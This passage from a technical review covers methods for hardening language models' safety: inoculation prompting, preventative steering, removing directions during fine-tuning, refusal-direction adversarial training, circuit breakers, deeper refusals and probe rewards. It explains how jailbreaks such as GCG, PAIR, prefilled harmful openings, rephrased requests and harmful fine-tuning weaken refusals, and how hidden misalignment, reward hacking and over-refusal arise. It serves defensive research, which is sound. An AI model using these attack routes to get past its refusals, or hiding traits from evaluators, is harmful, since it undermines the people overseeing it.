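A more serious problem is that the trait may only be hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data that led them to identify as Hitler. The inoculation prompt asked them to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might. None of the inoculated models identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt, and close paraphrases had a similar effect.

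*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts by the activations they produce just before the model answers. Prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when these activations resembled those from inoculated training, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation, from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests that even developers who choose inoculation could use activations to pick prompts for testing the finished model.

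*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaces the English prompt with a new token, which the developer removes before deployment so that users can't type it. This worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment. The paper's analysis suggests that even when the method works, it stops users from eliciting the behaviour but doesn't remove it from the model.

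Preventative steering may have a milder version of the same problem. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with one system prompt, then tested them again with another. With the second prompt, the evil score fell from 33 to 5 after preventative steering and from 32 to 1 after inoculation, while the unprotected model's score stayed very high. The remaining trait was therefore largely tied to the training context, and a developer who tests with only one system prompt could badly underestimate the trait.

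### Remove the direction during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Rather than supplying the unwanted direction, it prevents the model from using it while it learns:

1. Find directions that fine-tuning is likely to use. One way is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Another is to use the features of an SAE.
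2. Judge which directions represent something unwanted.
3. Remove them from the activations at every step of fine-tuning. For a direction d of length one, this means replacing h with h − (h · d)d.
4. Stop removing them when training ends.

Blocking a general "bad character" direction during fine-tuning is meant to make the model find a narrower way to fit the training data. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (using PCA) and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. Casademunt and colleagues also applied it to unintended gender bias.

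Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version that removes only one direction, a persona vector built from misaligned and aligned answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. Removing the vector reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction reduced them only to 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code almost as often as the one with the random direction removed, so removing the vector seems to have weakened the broader misbehaviour more than the narrow task. Inoculation did better on the main measure, with no misaligned answers. Each figure comes from a single training run.

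*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a larger effect, but with a larger drawback. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in activations to find a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

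But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in the training data. Its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a good result if the advice was itself the problem, but the method did not separate the narrow behaviour from its broader effects. We can't conclude much more from this test, because Nadaf measured both the narrow and the broad behaviour with the same judge's alignment ratings. Anything that raises those ratings in general will also appear to erase the narrow behaviour.

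Removing the directions is less effective after training. When Nadaf removed them from a model that had already learned the bad advice, misalignment fell by only about a third. Stopping the weights from changing along the directions also isn't enough. When Nadaf removed the directions from the weight updates but not the activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the change. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues deleted the gradient's component along the evil vector, an otherwise unprotected model became just as evil. The model apparently has to do without the direction while it processes the training examples.

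Drake and Eberstadt warn against removing a persona direction when the training data is openly harmful, such as bad medical advice, citing the experiment in which steering away from the persona doubled the misalignment. Nadaf points out that subtracting a vector differs from removing a direction. Subtraction can push the score below zero, which training can then compensate for, whereas removal holds the score at zero however the weights change. Nadaf's own method worked on openly bad advice. The two studies used different model sizes and fine-tuning methods, so the question isn't settled, but the case against subtraction is much stronger than the case against removal.

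A developer can also target SAE features. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, had a language model label the features of models that predict from discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. During fine-tuning, they subtracted the features for irrelevant patterns such as note templates:

new activation = h − sum of (feature's activity × feature's direction)

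The subtraction leaves intact whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. It improved predictions over ordinary fine-tuning of the same models, but the task tested robustness, not safety, and the subtraction stays in place when the model is used.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) proposes a penalty instead of a hard removal. The developer first fine-tunes a model normally and finds the SAE features behind its misalignment, much as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-4o. A second fine-tuning run then penalizes moving those features further in the harmful direction than in the original model. The drawback is that the developer must train a misaligned model first.

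### What preventative steering does to refusals

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserves a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models still refused such requests after preventative steering.

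They fine-tuned each model on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. They measured the trait, coherence, MMLU and three safety results: the attack success rate on HarmBench, the StrongREJECT score, and how often the model complied with the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The table compares results without steering to results at the maximum strength. Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

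| Model | Trait | HarmBench, no steering | HarmBench, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

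Hallucination steering affected refusals much more than hallucination. Most of the safety gain appeared by strength 1.25, when the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. Results also improved on StrongREJECT but were less favourable on XSTest. Both Qwen models' attack success rates approached zero on the other two tests, but the 7B model still complied with 25–30% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, and the 14B model with 37–43%. On Llama, the attack success rate fell to a minimum of 14.5% at strength 2.25 and then rose.

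Sycophancy steering had mixed effects on the safety tests. Llama became slightly worse on HarmBench, but its compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The larger Qwen model improved from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT and stayed level on HarmBench, but its XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Coherence and MMLU hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes.

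Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. They also note that the hallucination data seems to have badly weakened refusals by itself, since attack success without steering was far higher after hallucination training than after sycophancy training. So steering may have limited the damage rather than made the models safer than they were originally. The audit did not include the safety tests on the original models, so its results can't show whether this is the case.

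The capital-letters experiment suggests another possible explanation, which is that strong steering can stop a model from learning other things the same data teaches. Examples of confidently made-up answers may also teach a model to answer every request. If so, steering that blocks some of that lesson would preserve refusals even if hallucination and refusal have no special connection. Steering with a random vector of the same length would have helped to test this.

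Every figure in the audit comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval. The large drops on hallucination data are probably real, since they appear in all three models, but Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% could easily be noise. Tang and colleagues used only XSTest's unsafe prompts, so some of the models that looked safer may also have been refusing more harmless requests.

### Choose the layer, the strength and the stopping point

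Most researchers have chosen layers based on earlier work on steering, which found the middle and later layers most effective. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used layer 16 or 20 for this reason. Tang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, at layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. For the 14B model, which has 48 layers, they chose layers 34 and 27 to match those relative depths, without testing whether other layers worked better.

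A developer can check a candidate vector before training by measuring the gradient on a couple of hundred examples, with and without the vector. Ideally, the gradient pushes the model towards the trait without the vector and away from it with the vector. For hallucination in Qwen3-4B, Grant and colleagues found that the gradient already pushed away from the trait without the vector, and preventative steering lowered the trait score only from 99.2 to 98.5. For talking like a pirate, adding the vector reversed the push, and the score fell from 95 to 2.5. The check also correctly predicted that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that a sycophancy vector would do little against evil. However, the check can mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient for hallucination reversed strongly, but the vector protected poorly against the trait. Comparing several layers in this way seems sensible,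 although Grant and colleagues used the check to compare traits and models, not to choose a layer.

Adding or removing the direction more strongly blocks more of the trait, but the model also learns less of everything else. The table shows how evil the model became after training on the evil answers written in capitals, and how much of its own text was in capitals.

| Protection | Evil score | Capital letters |
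|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 99% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61 | 97% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 33 | 58% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18 | 12% |
| Steering, strength 6 | 4 | 4% |
| Inoculation, five prompts | 62 | 82% |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 33 | 50% |
| Inoculation, one prompt | 2 | 2% |

Neither method removed most of the evil without affecting the capitals. A developer could run the same kind of test with a harmless habit or, better, measure the skill the data is meant to teach, then choose the highest strength that preserves enough of it. Published strengths are a poor guide. Grant and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B to 37 at strength 2, while Tang and colleagues reduced it only to 60 at strength 3, though both used the same model, layer and vector extraction method.

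Training time matters more for inoculation than for preventative steering. The evil score levelled off early in training with steering, but kept rising with inoculation. After one pass through the capitalised data, a model trained with three inoculation prompts had learned only 9% as much evil as an unprotected model, but also only 9% as much capitalisation. After three passes, it had learned 35% as much evil and 51% as much capitalisation. Stopping training early when using inoculation therefore gives up much of what the developer wanted to teach.

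With preventative steering, a developer can probably train until the intended skill stops improving, as long as they test each checkpoint without the vector. Those tests should measure how often the model refuses both harmful and harmless requests, because nobody has yet tracked how these refusal rates change during a steered training run.

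## Strengthen refusals by training on internal representations and selected weights

A model can refuse almost every plainly harmful request and still comply when someone disguises one. Three findings from 2024 help explain this: refusal depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and a small share of a model's layers and neurons is responsible for much of the refusal behaviour. Each finding suggested a way to train refusals that are harder to get around.

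### Refuse without the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) contrasted harmful and harmless instructions to find the refusal direction, described earlier, in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse even harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

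Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tested whether jailbreaks work by weakening this direction. Their four attacks included GCG, which uses gradients to search for text to add to a request, and PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Successful attacks moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, much more closely than chance would explain. Most of the attacks stopped working when the researchers reset the activations' component along the refusal direction to its average for undisguised harmful requests.

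The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. Restoring it might therefore stop an attack that had worked in some other way. But together, the two results are good evidence that these attacks succeed in large part by weakening this direction.

Yu and colleagues then trained models to refuse while the direction was suppressed:

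1. Every four training steps, they recomputed the direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training changes the activations.
2. For a random share of the harmful requests, they subtracted the difference between the harmful and harmless averages from the activations, and trained the model to refuse anyway.
3. They trained on the other harmful requests, and on harmless requests with helpful answers, in the ordinary way.

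In the earlier two-number example, the harmful and harmless averages differed by (3, 4). Subtracting this difference from Harmful A's activation, (4, 5), leaves (1, 1), which is Harmless A's activation. A model with only those two numbers could no longer tell the two requests apart. A real activation has thousands of other numbers, and the training pushes the model to find signs of harm among them. The developer stops suppressing the direction once training ends.

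The training data had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 safe XSTest prompts. The table shows attack success rates, and its last column shows how many of 100 other safe XSTest prompts the model answered. "Direction suppressed" is an attack that changes the activations directly. Embedding training is an earlier method that trains a model to refuse despite noise added to its input vectors. The noise is chosen to make the model as harmful as possible.

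| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Direction suppressed | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary refusals | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Embedding training | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal direction | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
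| Mistral 7B | Ordinary refusals | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Embedding training | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal direction | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | None | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Ordinary refusals | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | Embedding training | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal direction | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

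Ordinary refusal training used the same data and differed only in not suppressing the direction. It hardly helped against GCG, so suppressing the direction clearly added protection. The side effects of suppression were small. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points on Llama and Mistral and rose slightly on Gemma, and Mistral refused four more safe prompts in every hundred, the same as after ordinary refusal training.

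The advantage over embedding training is less clear. The two methods did about equally well against GCG, and the biggest gap is on the attack that suppresses the refusal direction, which is almost exactly what the new method trains against. The new method's main advantage may be that it needs much less compute. Each step takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, while embedding training takes 11 of each. None of the baselines suppressed a random direction of the same size, so it is also unclear whether the gain came from targeting the refusal direction in particular.

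GCG still succeeded sometimes, often with text that made the Llama model answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the direction did not cover these cases because the harmless instructions used to compute it were too uniform, and they recommend a more varied set. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that refusal directions transfer across languages. If so, the change of language may not fully explain why these attacks succeeded.

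Later work also questions whether one direction is enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes separate directions for different kinds of request that a model should refuse, and breaks them down into SAE features to see how much they overlap. If the differences matter, a model trained to refuse without one direction could still depend on another. With reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, developers also have to choose where to compute the direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes one direction at the end of the prompt and another across the reasoning. Yu and colleagues computed theirs only at the end of the prompt, so a developer would need to check whether that is still the right place.

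### Teach the model to turn back part-way

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the next-token predictions of chat models with those of their base models. On harmful answers, the predictions differed most at the first few tokens and were similar after that.

The opening words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%. Training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal.

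To see why this is fragile, suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, which looks very safe. But if an attacker can get the model past the first token, it will still produce the rest with probability 0.9.

Ordinary training data doesn't correct this. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start of the response, since it would be unnatural to write half of a harmful answer and then decline. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

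Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples themselves. Each one contains a harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They trained the model to predict only the refusal:

loss = 0.2 × error on the refusal after k harmful tokens + 0.8 × error on ordinary answers

Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The ordinary answers were the model's own earlier responses to harmless instructions, which should discourage other changes to its behavior. The researchers used only 256 harmful examples, and trained Llama 2 7B Chat further rather than repeating its safety training from scratch.

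| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

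The training worked well against attacks that start the model's answer with harmful tokens, which the training examples imitate. It also worked well against attacks that vary the sampling settings, even though the examples don't cover those. GCG still succeeded almost one time in five. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval doesn't measure over-refusal, which is a concern for a model that has learned to break off in the middle of an answer.

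This method is based on a comparison of the models' output probabilities and doesn't use activations. It is easy to adopt because the remedy is a new kind of training example.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) pursues the same aim by organising preference training into stages. On 200 unsafe answers, its method made the tokens less likely at nearly every position. The total effect was about three times as large as with standard DPO on each of three models, and averaged 2.7 times as large between tokens 20 and 100. The models also resisted harmful openings better. Developers may therefore be able to deepen refusals partly through how they organise preference training, without writing unnatural examples.

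*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models often still represent harm well into a harmful answer. This signal is hard to read from the answer's tokens, but it becomes clear if the developer inserts the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. It also gets stronger as the answer gets longer. A model may therefore have the information it needs to stop, even when training has not taught it to use that information.

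### Redirect harmful representations with circuit breakers

Circuit breakers also act after a model has started a harmful answer. They change the model's activations so that it can't easily continue, rather than training it to write a refusal at that point. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) start with two copies of a model. They freeze one and train the other with LoRA, using two losses.

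The rerouting loss applies to harmful text:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(original activation, new activation))

The loss is zero once the trained copy's activation is at right angles to the frozen copy's. If the frozen copy's activation is (3, 4) and the trained copy's is (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, so the loss is 0.96. If the trained copy's activation is (4, −3), the loss is zero. It is also zero at (−3, −4), so pushing the activation past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further.

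The retain loss applies to text that the model should go on handling as before:

retain loss = distance between the original activation and the new activation

If a harmless activation moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the retain loss is 1. During training, the weight on the rerouting loss falls steadily from α to α/2, while the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to α/2. Training therefore focuses first on disrupting harmful activations, then increasingly on preserving harmless ones.

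Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so harmful training text that includes the request may produce activations associated with refusing. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the text used to preserve the model's existing behavior, so that training wouldn't damage its ordinary ability to refuse.

The developer collects examples of harmful text and trains the model to move its activations on them away from their original values. This doesn't require finding a direction or working out what any activation means. When the training works, the model may produce incoherent text instead of a polite refusal.

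| Test | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Answer starts with harmful text | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attack on input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
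| Harmless WildChat requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

General ability hardly changed. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53, whereas a version trained against GCG attacks scored 6.00. The more noticeable drawback was over-refusal, which almost tripled on Llama. The method worked better on new kinds of harm when they were closer to the training data. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalized better than training on cybercrime alone.

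We can't use these figures to decide whether circuit breakers work better than training without the refusal direction, because Yu and colleagues used different requests and judges. The original Llama 3 8B model, for example, has a GCG success rate of 44.5% here and 27.1% in their tests. They took their training requests from the circuit breaker dataset but did not use circuit breakers as a baseline.

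Zou and colleagues did make one very useful comparison, with a simpler use of the same internal signal. They trained probes on the same data, and stopped an answer as soon as a probe flagged any token as harmful. They set the probes to refuse about as many harmless requests as circuit breakers did. Over five tests, the average success rate was:

| Protection | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
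| None added | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The probes therefore achieved most of the improvement without changing the model's weights. The comparison probably overstates their effectiveness, though, because the attackers did not know about them and did not try to evade them. Circuit breakers also have a practical advantage when a developer releases the weights, because a user can switch off a separate probe much more easily than they can undo a change to the model.

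The original robustness figures may also be too optimistic. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate against circuit breaker models by making a few simple changes to the attack on input embeddings. That attack requires access to the model's internals, and Schwinn cautions that the result might not carry over to more realistic attacks. But it should make developers wary of treating a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks as the most an attacker could achieve.

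### Test refusals on requests that aren't commands

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Mood Matters* that simply changing the grammatical form of a harmful request can make a model more likely to comply. They took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and rewrote each in seven other forms, such as questions, conditionals and passives. They sampled ten answers to each version and counted an attack as successful if at least one answer was harmful. In all 16 models they tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, at least one other form succeeded more often than commands. The increase in success rate ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B.

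The models still seemed to represent the harm in requests that were not phrased as commands, but this did not reliably lead them to refuse. A simple classifier built on activations for commands was about 70% accurate both on new commands and on the other forms of request.

Klerings and colleagues report that neither circuit breakers nor the deeper refusals of Qi and colleagues fix this. The result is rather surprising for circuit breakers, because they act on the harmful answer, which should look much the same however the user phrased the request. It suggests that how well circuit breakers disrupt the answer depends more on the prompt than the method's rationale implies.

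The researchers traced the problem to training data. In three public datasets used after pretraining, 59% to 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the dataset and training stage. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on two versions of a dataset in which 1% of the examples taught safety. The safety requests were all commands in one version and took a mixture of forms in the other.

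| Form of the harmful request | Safety examples all commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 49% | 13% |

The highest rate in the table fell from 85%, for conditionals, to 23%, for commands. Klerings and colleagues describe the worst-case rate as falling from 85% to 8%, but those figures are both for conditionals, which were the worst form only before the change. The drop to 23% is still a large improvement, and the model's scores on four tests of general ability barely changed. The researchers suspect that commands became riskier because most of the remaining training data still taught the model to follow them, while fewer of the safety examples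 were commands.

They present the experiment as a test of the cause, not as a complete repair. Still, the remedy it demonstrates needs no access to activations once the developer knows about the problem. Testing the rephrased requests was enough to find the problem, and the internal analysis helped explain it.

### Freeze the parts that carry refusals

Developers also want refusals to survive later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six steps the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. If a few parts of the network produce most of the refusal behaviour, it makes sense to try protecting them.

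Lee and colleagues describe how researchers look for the parts of a model that are critical to its safety. They remove layers, attention heads or individual weights, or scale a component up or down, and measure how much the model's safety changes. (LARF, described earlier, uses scaling to choose the layer with which it filters data.) The developer can then freeze the safety-critical layers during later fine-tuning, so that only the rest of the model changes. The developer can also strengthen refusals by training only the neurons that matter most for safety, which should leave other abilities largely alone.

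The main objection to freezing is that fine-tuning can change what a model does without changing the frozen parts. In the earlier toy model, later layers refuse a request if the first number in the activation is above 2.5. Suppose a developer freezes those layers, and fine-tuning then changes an earlier layer so that it lowers the first number by 2. For the three harmful prompts, the number falls from 4, 5 and 3 to 2, 3 and 1. The model now complies with two of the three, although the refusal rule has not changed. Fine-tuning could also change a layer after the frozen ones so that it no longer uses their output.

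Klerings and colleagues provide some evidence that refusals in a real model are vulnerable in this way. In Gemma 2 2B, they took a refusal direction from layer 15 and searched layers 1 to 5 for SAE features that influence it. One feature in layer 5 responds to commands. The model had answered some harmful requests phrased in other grammatical forms, but it refused all of them when the researchers amplified this feature. Amplifying random features had this effect only 18% of the time on average. If a developer froze the layers around layer 15, training could still change this earlier influence on refusal.

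Training a model without the refusal direction can make its refusals depend much less on that direction. When the direction was suppressed, the original Llama 3 8B model complied with 53.3% of harmful requests, and the retrained one with only 10.4%. If training can shift refusals onto other signals, it can presumably also work around a frozen part of the model.

Attempts to block a learned trait have run into the same problem. When Nadaf stopped the weights from changing along a set of persona directions, fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned the model just as much. This shows that fine-tuning can still produce a behaviour through other changes when the ones that look most relevant are blocked. The experiment concerned directions and emergent misalignment, not safety layers and refusals, so it doesn't prove that freezing layers would fail.

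Experiments that remove a component show whether the model needs it now, but not which components fine-tuning could use to change the behaviour later. A map of safety-critical components is therefore better suited to diagnosing a model than to choosing which components to lock. The map may also not apply to other models. Sinha and colleagues found that the same preference-training method could change internal features differently in different model families, although they studied general preferences, not refusals.

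### Protect the first tokens instead

Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by constraining the model's outputs. Any weight can change in their method, but the model's predictions for the first few tokens must stay close to those of the original. For each token of a training answer, they define:

Δ = log(original model's probability) − log(current model's probability)

The loss for that token is:

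loss = (2/β) × log(1 + exp(β × Δ))

The constant β sets the strength of the constraint. The gradient of the loss is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight of 2 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). At the start of training the two models agree, so Δ is zero and the weight is 1. If training makes a token 2.7 times as likely, Δ is about −1. With β = 2, the weight falls to 0.24, so this token has much less effect on further training. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.95. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for all the others.

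The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. In the first three rows, an attacker chooses the fine-tuning data. The last three rows cover ordinary tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary loss | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma 1.1, ordinary loss | Gemma 1.1, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Training to be absolutely obedient | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
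| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The constraint usually did little harm to performance on the intended task. The largest drop was in maths on Llama 2, where accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

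This protects refusals only if the developer controls the training, for example when customers fine-tune a model through a company's service. Someone who has the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead. The method also preserves the model's existing refusals without teaching it to refuse later in an answer, so an attacker who can supply the first words may still get past them. Training on the examples that turn to refusal partway through addresses that weakness, but Qi and colleagues found that a model trained this way remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. A developer who faces both threats would probably need both methods.

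Another option is to repair the weights after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues describe methods that subtract an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned version and use the difference as a safety direction for adjusting the most important weights. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the unaligned model and 0.50 in the aligned one, and fine-tuning leaves it at 0.35. The difference is 0.20, so adding half of it raises the weight to 0.45. But the difference also includes every other change between the two models, so the repair may alter the model's style or undo part of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

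Lee and colleagues' survey makes no quantitative comparisons, so a developer would have to test freezing directly. They would fine-tune three copies of the same model on the same harmful data, one with the safety layers frozen, one with an equal number of randomly chosen layers frozen, and one with Qi and colleagues' constraint. Freezing almost any layers can slow learning, so they should also train each copy on an ordinary task and compare versions that learned it equally well. If freezing the safety layers preserves refusals no better than freezing random layers, knowing where refusals happen has not helped to protect them.

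## Reward a model using signals read from its activations

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. A program can check the answer to a maths problem instantly, but checking a long biography is much slower because it means looking up dozens of claims. A developer can pay people to do this or use a language model with web search, but RL may need millions of grades.

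A probe can supply these grades at much lower cost. The developer pays for a limited number of careful grades, trains a probe to predict them from a model's activations, and uses the probe's score as the reward. Suppose the model writes four corrections of the same false claim, and the probe scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Training compares each score with the average, 0.5. It makes the first correction more likely (+0.4) and the last two less likely (−0.1 and −0.3), and doesn't push the second in either direction. The model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

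In an early example, Papadatos and Freedman (*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, 2024) used a probe to penalise signs of sycophancy inside a reward model. This made several open models less sycophantic. Their method changes the reward itself, whereas Shi and colleagues used a reward model's internals to clean its training data.

When answers are easy to check, a probe may add very little. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small model that learned to cheat by copying a value from the prompt. A probe detected this almost perfectly, but so would a simple text search.

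### Reward good corrections of false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, first had Gemma write about 77,000 long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out almost 5 million claims and checked them with web search. It found about 23% of them unsupported. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

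1. The first finds the tokens that make up each claim.
2. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false. A claim that scores 0.7 or more goes back to the model, which must maintain, correct or retract it.
3. The third estimates whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one.
4. The fourth estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right part of the claim.

Only the last two probes supply rewards. A correction receives up to 0.95, depending on its probe score. A retraction receives at most about 0.62, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. Vague responses and responses that maintain the claim receive nothing, and illegible ones receive −0.2. An adjustable penalty on retractions keeps the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

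During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text. The reward depends only on that text, so the new model can't raise it by rearranging its own activations. The new model could still find wording that the probes wrongly score highly. Together, the frozen copy and the probes act as a reward model in which only the probes, a small final part, have been trained for the task.

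The table shows how much each setup reduced false claims compared with the original model. In every row except the first, the probes also run while the model answers, and the model adds corrections and retractions to its text as it writes.

| Set-up | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| RL-trained model without probes | 10% |
| Original model with probes | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on the reward probes' data, with probes | 39% |
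| RL-trained model with probes | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 attempts | 58% |

Achieving the 58% figure therefore requires the developer to keep running the probes after deployment. RL added about 26 percentage points to what the original model achieved with the same probes. Much of the benefit comes from putting corrections into the text early, which seems to make the model write more carefully afterward.

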